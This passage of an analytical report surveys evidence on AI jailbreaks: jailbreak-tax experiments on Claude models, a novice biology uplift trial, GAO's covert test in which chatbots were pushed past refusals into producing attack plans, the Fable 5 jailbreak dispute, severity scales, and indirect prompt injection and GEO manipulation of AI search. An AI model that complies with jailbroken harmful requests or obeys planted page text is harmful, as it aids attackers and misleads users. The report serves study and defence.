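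The finding was good news for developers because it suggested that an attacker who got past the safeguards would end up with a worse model. But both models and jailbreaks have changed since these experiments.

### The tax shrinks as models improve

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports a larger test of the tax. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested five of the company's Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They collected 28 jailbreaks from academic papers, expert testers at the British and American government institutes, and Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguise text with a cipher, and the other nine use techniques such as role-play.

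The researchers applied each jailbreak to multiple-choice questions that stood in for harmful ones. The questions came from five benchmarks covering biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and scientific reasoning. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model to think about the question and kept the best result, to avoid underestimating the attacker. An attacker without an answer key would have to guess which way was best, so the scores are close to a best case for the attacker.

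On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, and Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as it could, lost 7.7%. These losses are relative, so a drop from 60% to 40% correct counts as a loss of one third. The average losses in percentage points were 20.4 for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 for Opus 4.6.

Much of the difference comes from the ciphers. A model has to decode the question before it can answer, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. In a check of transcripts from three models, decoding success correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79). Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy only slightly on every model from Sonnet 4 upwards. Accuracy also tended to fall further when a jailbreak added more text to the question.

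Zhu and colleagues separately tested whether the jailbreaks could get 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers that Anthropic runs around its stronger models. Most of the jailbreaks failed almost every time. Some complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of requests through, but the models lost roughly a third of their accuracy, so many attackers still face a trade-off between getting through and getting a good answer. The strongest attack, which was automated, largely avoided this trade-off. It got 92% to 100% of its requests through, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy.

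The researchers recommend against relying on the jailbreak tax in safety cases, the arguments developers make that a model is safe enough to deploy. Their conclusion is easier to believe because Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to publish it about its own models. Models from other companies may behave differently. Anthropic has released stronger models since, and if the trend holds, the jailbreak tax on those will be even smaller.

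For uplift, the capability a model keeps after a jailbreak matters more than the percentage it loses. The most important result is that a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker can therefore get better answers from a strong model, even though the jailbreak lowers its performance, than from a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

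Jailbreaks may still reduce a model's performance on harder tasks. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. The researchers call this pattern suggestive because they used only five benchmarks. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse requests by 40% on average. If larger experiments confirm this, an attacker who wants a model to carry out a long operation may lose much more of the model's capability than one who wants facts.

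### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A high score on multiple-choice biology questions doesn't show that a model can help a person do biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a preregistered randomised trial to test whether models can give that help. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus from genetic material. One group could use the internet, and the other could use both the internet and language models.

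Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%) finished the core sequence of tasks. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.76).

The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that a language model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

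Too few people finished for this trial to rule out uplift from language models. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about ten percentage points worse with a model to about seven points better, and a seven-point gain would have doubled the internet group's rate. The trial is evidence against the claim that access to a mid-2025 model made most novices competent, because an effect that large would have been hard to miss.

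The experiment measured what access to language models added to internet access, the first of the two baselines described above, but it also did not test jailbreaks. A jailbreak that made the models' answers worse would presumably have added less. On the other hand, the models are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist might have got more out of them than the novices did. Despite these limits, it is the only experiment described here that answers the third question, because it had a comparison group.

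### The GAO test

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, tried to get attack plans from four popular chatbots without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to look into malicious uses of AI. GAO released the results on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), report number GAO-27-108814.

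GAO's investigators used Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most popular platforms as of April 2026. They randomly assigned two to a scenario in which a bomb causes mass casualties, and two to one in which an attack on the electrical grid causes economic harm. GAO labels the platforms A to D in its results, so readers can't tell which product produced which results. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all consumer models.

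According to Albeu's *Hetimi amerikan zbulon rrezikun*, an Albanian news report, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users who knew little about AI. Their prepared questions produced nothing harmful, but they made progress by following up on the chatbots' replies. All four platforms resisted in some way, such as by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and had a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. Each plan included a method and specific targets in a major American city, and three of the four also suggested when to attack. GAO has not published its prompts.

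This test answers the first of the three questions. Four widely used products complied with requests their developers meant them to refuse, and the investigators needed no exotic methods. The other two are harder to settle from this test.

GAO found the plans "largely viable", according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It checked them through research, surveillance of sites and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts it could safely test. The investigators changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO assessed whether the information could assist planning, which is a lower standard than whether an attack would succeed.

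The strongest evidence that the plans were usable concerns the explosives. In an interview for Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said that a bomb squad commander had looked at the instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate. Other parts of the plans were weaker. IBTimes UK mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers, and an attack date on which the expected event wasn't taking place. Walsh told Cybernews that the explosives plans were "free of hallucinations" and that the errors were in the grid plans. But only the explosives plans gave exact dates, so one of them must have contained the wrong date. Perhaps Walsh meant that only the device instructions were free of hallucinations.

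It's also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. Both statements can be true. A real novice would lack the investigators' experience and might produce a worse plan.

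GAO's test included no comparison without AI, and nobody tried to write the same plans with a search engine. In its summary of the report, GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Such a speedup can be real uplift even when every fact is public, but GAO measured only the hours and had no measurement behind "weeks or months". When Anthropic raised the lack of a comparison, GAO agreed that a controlled one would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation, according to IBTimes UK.

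Chatbots quite plausibly save time here, since much of their use is gathering scattered information into a plan. To find out how much, GAO could have given half of a group of novices a chatbot and the other half a search engine, set everyone the same deadline, and asked experts to mark the plans without knowing which tool each novice had used. Hong and colleagues designed their trial in roughly this way. GAO would have needed far more than four tests to do this. It accepted Anthropic's points that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results don't support comparisons between platforms.

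**How the companies replied.** All four companies said they had improved their products since GAO's test. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) has the fullest account of their replies. Anthropic said it assumes any single protection can fail, so it uses several layers. It also asked GAO for enough detail to reproduce the results, as quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Google described its pre-launch checks and pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models.

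SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates accounts according to risk, and that it considers the paid American accounts GAO used lower risk than free or foreign ones. This is a reasonable way to avoid annoying honest customers, but an attacker with an American payment card may then face weaker safeguards.

Some safeguards took effect only after the investigators had read the answers. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

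OpenAI gave the most specific reply. According to IBTimes UK, it reviewed 325 responses and reran the prompts on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO's report contains no independent check of OpenAI's test. FedScoop adds that OpenAI judged that three of the original responses did not meet its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts that had produced them.

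If those three responses were among the 325, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules in fewer than 1% of its responses. Such a low attack success rate would look excellent for the model's defenses, but GAO still got a plan. An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly, and can also combine answers that break no rule on their own.

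## Rating a jailbreak's severity: the Claude Fable 5 dispute

Five months before GAO published its results, the US government had to decide how dangerous a jailbreak was. Neither the government nor the company that made the model had an agreed scale for rating it.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found that asking Fable 5 to fix flaws in code could get it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

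The government learned of Amazon's report, and on 12 June it issued an export control directive, an order restricting who may receive a technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer that evening. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

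### The case for the order

The government's reasoning is unclear. In a 12 June statement, which Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics about the national security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote when the controls ended that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which doesn't explain what they had feared.

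Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay for security practitioners, summarises the concern as follows: if people can jailbreak a frontier model into helping with cyberattacks, its abilities threaten national security in the wrong hands. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The model behind Fable 5 is exceptionally good at hacking.
2. Safeguards are all that keeps the public from using this ability.
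3. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards and obtained material that could help an attacker.
4. After one such failure, nobody can quickly tell what else will get through, so the government should assume the worst.

Anthropic itself supplied much of the support for the first two premises. It says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 is safe for general use because of its safeguards. It also accepts that Amazon found a bypass, but does not accept that the results were dangerous.

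Most of the disagreement is therefore about the fourth premise. That premise is somewhat plausible, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and a small bypass can lead to a larger one. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues similarly that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk domains. But its example is the Fable 5 shutdown, and the government's reaction can't show that the jailbreak was dangerous.

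The premise is also too broad. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If so, and if every bypass that touches on hacking justified a withdrawal, no model with hacking abilities could stay on sale for long.

The order doesn't fit the argument very well either. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users were approved partners with less need of a jailbreak. A general worry about foreigners using a very capable model would explain both features better. But export controls restrict foreign access, so officials may have just used the power they had. Axios, which Willison also quotes, reported that personality clashes played a part, but it relied on unnamed sources.

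### The case against it

Anthropic's reply was that the jailbreak was narrow, that it gave attackers nothing new, and that the work it unlocked was defensive.

To support the second claim, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of these vulnerabilities.

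Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, supported the third claim. Anthropic had shown her the report and, she said, wasn't paying her. In the passages Willison quotes, she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code to which they had deliberately added vulnerabilities. They then took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs. She argues that defenders do this work every day, and that a developer can't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

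Moussouris denies that this was a "guardrail bypass". Under the definition used here it was a jailbreak, because Anthropic had configured Fable 5 to block the behaviour. But a safeguard can fail without giving an attacker anything of value. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would slip through, and it calls these probably harmless requests a safety margin. It rates a jailbreak as minor if it unblocks only requests in this margin or, sometimes, ambiguous ones, and it puts Amazon's technique in this class.

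Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether the technique would also have unlocked Fable 5 abilities that weaker models lack, because weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report too. Testers could check this by applying the technique to code with vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't. If Fable 5 still failed to find them, the bypass would be minor, because it wouldn't unlock those abilities. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

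Outside evidence favours Anthropic but doesn't settle the dispute. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and found both extraordinarily strong. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI reports that it ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, looking for universal jailbreaks, and found none for Fable 5. But FAR.AI published this on 29 July, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, and a search for universal jailbreaks doesn't measure how far one narrow technique would have reached.

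The published evidence favors Anthropic's position on what Amazon's researchers obtained, since models already on sale could produce the same thing. There is less evidence about what else the researchers could have obtained, which was the question the government had to answer on 12 June.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Moussouris is right about what the technique was, some of the people the classifier hinders are defenders fixing their own software.

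### Anthropic's scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five bands. CJS-0 is for findings that Anthropic treats as merely informational, and CJS-1 to CJS-4 stand for low, medium, high and critical severity. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have, which is the uplift discussed in the previous section. The top score of 4 goes to output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, if misuse would have severe consequences.
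- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores 0.

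Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. Anthropic asks whether the output would help an expert hacker when it rates capability gain, and whether the attacker has to be good at using language models when it rates ease of weaponisation. A jailbreak could produce output that helps a professional hacker and still take an expert prompter several days to reproduce.

Reviewers first score capability gain. If the score is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0 and stop. Otherwise they add the four scores to get a provisional band. They may raise the band if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the output is dangerous enough on its own, no fix will be available soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

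Without the stopping rule, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing could still get a high total for being famous and easy to use. Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding points is roughly like multiplying dangers. Suppose each point triples the danger (an invented figure). A score of 2 on one axis then multiplies it by nine and a score of 1 on another by three, so a total of 3 points means 27 times the danger. But a score of 0 multiplies the danger by one, when a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing ought to multiply it by zero.

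Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces an example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 if the example appears in ordinary tutorials.

If Anthropic is right about what the Amazon technique yielded, that jailbreak would also be rated CJS-0. The stopping rule builds Anthropic's main argument from June into the scale. The rule may still be right, but people who accepted the government's fourth premise would want a way to score a jailbreak before anyone has tested everything it can unlock.

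### Log4Shell, three times

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging library that a vast number of Java programs use. The vulnerability became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines three versions of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell.

The first two take place in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool or model can find the vulnerability. The capability gain is then large, because an attacker would have a way into much of the internet that they couldn't get anywhere else.

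The other axes still matter at that date. If the technique finds Log4Shell and nothing else, it scores 0 for breadth, which lowers the sum. A low score would be strange for one of the most serious vulnerabilities ever found, but Anthropic can raise a score for reasons that include a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. If the same technique also finds other types of vulnerability, it scores higher for breadth and its score may not need to be raised.

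In the third version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model, which then finds Log4Shell. Every scanner now detects this vulnerability, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. Criminals can still break into unpatched servers, but they don't need the jailbreak to do it.

The model does the same thing in all three versions, and only the alternatives change. A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the reviewers used for comparison.

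### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* points out how closely it resembles Anthropic's draft. The Forum also covers only cyber jailbreaks and also uses four dimensions, but it scores each from 0 to 3:

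| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Highly skilled people have to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
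| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

A jailbreak's severity is based on capability gain and scope, and its likelihood on ease of deployment and discovery. Reviewers combine the two into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how much the other scores can contribute. If the scores were simply added, a jailbreak with no capability gain and top scores for everything else would get 9 points out of 12, while one with the maximum gain and zeros elsewhere would get 3.

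Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals can already buy these attacks on the black market, so a jailbreak that provides an ordinary one scores 0 for capability gain. It would score higher if it provided a better attack than they could buy. The Forum stresses that developers should still deal with jailbreaks that score 0, following their usual policies.

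The two ends of the capability scale seem to use different baselines. A score of 0 is relative to other tools, while a score of 3 is relative to a model with no safeguards. If someone completely jailbreaks a weak model that is no better than free alternatives, the jailbreak removes every safeguard, which suggests a 3, but adds nothing to what the attacker could already do, which suggests a 0. The limiting role of capability gain implies that the score should be 0, and the Forum could make this explicit in the next version.

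Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

### Who sets the baseline?

Both scales depend on a baseline, which is what an attacker could do without the jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. In hacking, the baseline also changes quickly as people find new vulnerabilities and patch old ones. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that a capability that is advanced today may later become a common defensive practice.

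It is harder to decide whether the baseline should include other jailbroken models. FAR.AI estimated that its basic attacks could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had spent more than $14,200 each on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without finding one. FAR.AI warns that an attacker refused by one model can switch to another.

To an attacker, an easily jailbroken Grok is an existing tool. But if reviewers count it as one, poor safeguards at one company lower the scores of jailbreaks at every other company. In the extreme case, two equally capable models have the same weakness, and each jailbreak scores 0 because the other exists. Neither developer then has an urgent reason to fix its model, although attackers would lose a real capability if both did. If reviewers leave jailbroken rivals out, they avoid this problem but overstate what a single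 fix would achieve. They could publish both scores. A developer could use the first to see how much its own fix would help, and a government could use the second to see how much a fix across the industry would help.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) grades danger without this kind of baseline, so reviewers don't need to survey rival tools. It sorts hacking requests into four levels by how much work an attacker would still have to do to turn a minimally sufficient answer into an operation. A working exploit for an old vulnerability would presumably get the same grade today as on the day someone discovered the vulnerability, which makes the grade stable but less informative about what an attacker gains.

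0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, explains a score with no term for capability gain:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works for + 0.3 × quality of the output)

In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 out of 10. It works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and its output is 80% faithful to what the attacker asked for. A technique's 0DIN score rises if it works on more companies' models. Its score on the two capability scales may fall if those models all supply the same help, because attackers could then get it from any of them. The capability scales are therefore better for judging how much attackers would lose if one developer fixed the weakness, while 0DIN's score is a better measure of how widespread it is.

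### Can developers grade themselves?

A developer has an interest in a low severity score for jailbreaks of its own models. In June, the finding of zero capability gain greatly benefited Anthropic, which had run the comparison behind it. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor's ratings of its own security holes.

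Anthropic's rule against lowering a score gives some protection, because nobody can reduce the total once reviewers have added up the four axes. But the rule is weakest at the first step, the judgement about capability gain, where a developer has the most to benefit. A zero there ends the process before any scores are added up.

Rating jailbreaks without any help from developers would be difficult. To tell how much of a model's ability a jailbreak unlocks, testers need to compare the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, and only the developer of a closed model can provide that version. As a workable compromise, the developer could give outsiders access to it and let them assign the score. Anthropic has promised government testers early access to its models and safeguards, but it hasn't promised that they will decide the ratings.

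Resilient Cyber would prefer that a body such as OWASP maintain a common scale, and suggests building on OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. The essay's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and other government agencies, so moving the work there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

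Governments can also misjudge severity, and they too may have reasons to favor a particular answer. The June order was based on an assessment that outsiders couldn't check at the time. A score published with its comparisons would at least have shown outsiders whether the two sides disagreed about the technique, its results or the baseline.

### What the scales leave out

Both scales cover only cyber misuse, so they exclude the bomb plans in GAO's test, as well as ordinary scams, propaganda and sexual images. Someone could adapt the four axes to biological or chemical weapons, but the baseline would be harder to establish. Testers can try a hacking tool on their own computer, but Hong and colleagues needed a trial with 153 people to find out what a novice could do in a laboratory.

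The scales also fit the manipulation threat badly, even when it involves computer security. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and the recipient's assistant forwards the whole mailbox to the attacker. Any email program can forward messages, so the capability gain is arguably zero, and scoring on Anthropic's scale would stop there without accounting for the stolen mail.

For the manipulation threat, reviewers should start with what the assistant can access and do, rather than with capability gain. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with a model that has autonomous access to a company's infrastructure, and says the same jailbreak creates very different risks in each. Kumari reports that Microsoft also advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone.

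*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale of this kind for agents, running from L0 to L6. The scale rates the worst action in the agent's logs by the privileges it required, whether it went beyond the agent's assigned scope, and whether anyone could undo it. At L0, the agent refuses the injected instructions or completes only the user's task. At L6, for example, an agent sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it. The researchers applied the scale to AgentDojo, a standard test of hijacked agents, and found that an agent had leaked something outside its assigned scope even under a defence with an attack success rate of zero.

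## Manipulating what AI search and chat assistants tell people

An assistant can be useful to an attacker even if it only answers questions and has no access to anyone's mailbox. Outsiders can influence its answers, and people rely on those answers when they buy things, choose a clinic or decide what to believe about a war.

### How an outsider's text reaches the model

Suppose someone asks an AI search engine which dishwasher is quietest. Products differ in the details, but most go through roughly these steps:

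1. The software turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search index returns a list of web pages, and the software picks some of them.
3. The software downloads those pages and often reduces them to plain text.
4. It puts the text into the model's input, together with the operator's instructions and the user's question.
5. The model writes a single answer and lists some of the pages as references.

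Outsiders' text enters at step 3 and reaches the model at step 4. Anyone who can publish a web page or comment on one can supply this text without an account with the AI company. To succeed, they have to get the page picked in step 2 and then influence what the model writes in step 5. Most laboratory experiments test only whether they can influence the answer.

Text meant to manipulate an assistant can reach it in two other ways. Developers scrape the web for training data, so a model may learn a false claim months before anyone asks about it. Many assistants keep notes about each user between conversations, and text that gets into those notes can affect later answers.

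### Why a model may obey a web page

As Zhou and colleagues pointed out, everything reaches the model as one sequence of text. Developers put markers around each part to show whether it came from the operator, the user or a tool such as web search. They train the model to follow the user's requests and to treat web pages only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested what these markers do inside the model.

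The researchers took ordinary passages of web text and put each one, in turn, inside the markers for five different roles. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity which markers surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same for every role, the probes could only learn the effect of the markers.

Next, they took 200 real conversations and put the whole text inside the markers for tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the users' messages came from the user, and under 20% that they came from a tool. If the models had relied on the markers, the probes should have classed these messages as tool output. Inside these models, a sentence that sounds like a user's request is represented much like a real request, even if the markers show that it came from a web page. The researchers call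 this role confusion.

Role confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to hijack an assistant that was summarising a web page, using the same planted command each time and varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the probes scored the command least like a user's request to 70% when they scored it most like one. The pattern held even among texts in which the command was attributed to the same source, so role confusion is probably a large part of the cause, although some texts might also have been more persuasive than others.

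The probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep the roles further apart. Ye and colleagues doubt that current defences work by keeping roles apart, and think models mostly recognise attacks that resemble those in their training. In a separate test, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model, while injections that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. A model can therefore do well on a test of familiar attacks and still follow an attack that is worded differently.

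The researchers also suggest that text without commands might influence a model. An enthusiastic product page could make the model itself more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend the product. In a passage Willison quotes, they warn of text that shifts models "legally and at scale". They haven't tested this, and list it as a question for future research.

### Commands, claims and ordinary optimisation

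A dishwasher company that wants AI search engines to recommend its machine can do any of the following:

- **Hide a command.** The company adds text to its page, invisible to human visitors, that tells AI systems to rank its dishwasher first. This is indirect prompt injection.
- **Publish false or slanted claims.** The company invents noise measurements, or pays for a dozen supposedly independent rankings with its dishwasher at the top. This text contains no instructions. The model summarises the pages as it should, and the answer is wrong because the pages are.
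- **Improve the page.** The company puts the real noise level in a clear table and answers the questions that buyers ask. This is ordinary search optimisation, and it may make the answer better.

Marketers use the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for all of these. *SafeGEO* (2026), a study of AI shopping recommendations, defines an attack by its result. A rewritten page counts as an attack if it promotes a product that is worse than the alternatives or that fails one of the buyer's firm requirements, without any change to the product itself. The study's 22 types of attack include both text addressed to the assistant and pages that leave out a drawback. This is a good definition of harm to the buyer, but it is hard to apply outside a laboratory because there is seldom an agreed ranking of products to check the answer against.

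Hidden commands, false claims and ordinary optimisation normally aren't jailbreaks, because developers don't train models to refuse to recommend dishwashers. A hidden command comes closest, since it gets past the model's training to ignore instructions in web pages, but the model is still allowed to recommend the product. False claims and ordinary optimisation aren't prompt injection either, since they don't give the model instructions. A model that refuses every harmful request could still recommend whichever dishwasher has the most paid rankings.

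### From Bing Chat to current products

In *Not What You've Signed Up For*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. To avoid exposing the public, they opened their own pages in Microsoft's browser, where Bing Chat could read the open page. Text hidden in a page could make the assistant give a false summary, suppress a news source or steer the user towards a fraudulent link. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

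In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave a model a catalogue of fictitious coffee machines to recommend to shoppers. They used software to search for a string of text that, when added to a machine's entry, would raise its rank. The method raised the rank of a machine that the model had rarely recommended and of one that usually came second.

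Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) used pages they controlled to test what they called preference manipulation on commercial systems. The manipulation raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field. They also described a prisoner's dilemma in which each seller gains by manipulating the assistant, but the answers get worse for everyone if all sellers do it.

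The same survey explains why such results may not carry over to real searches. In 2024 Pfrommer and colleagues moved a product up by about three places on a Perplexity model, but they gave the model the web addresses, so it didn't have to find the page. Jin and colleagues (2026) often got a product to first place in tests on four families of models, but they supplied a fixed list of ten products, and their method could invent reviews. Both experiments skipped step 2, which a seller has to go through.

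*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an image-based attack on a newer product, OpenAI's web browser ChatGPT Atlas. The researchers took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's photo with a picture of a candy watch, subtly altered so that a vision model would process it like an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than its competitors. The image contained no command, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would not have blocked it.

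### A paid network in China

In March 2026 China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants, within a few days, to recommend a nonexistent product as the best in its category. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then mapped one such service. The researchers paid a vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company and started from the accounts that posted them. They searched for other brands those accounts promoted and found more accounts that posted about the same brands at the same times. In total, they identified 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and classed 466,357 of those accounts' articles as paid promotion.

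The median account in the network on the video platform Bilibili had nine followers, so the articles depend on search engines and assistants to find them. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, articles that rank products or answer a buyer's question rose from 16% of promotions in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants added web search. Few of the articles seem to address AI systems directly. Titles that mention an AI assistant made up 0.9% of promotions in 2026, about the same share as among the accounts' other posts. The network relies mostly on persuasion, so a search for hidden commands would miss it.

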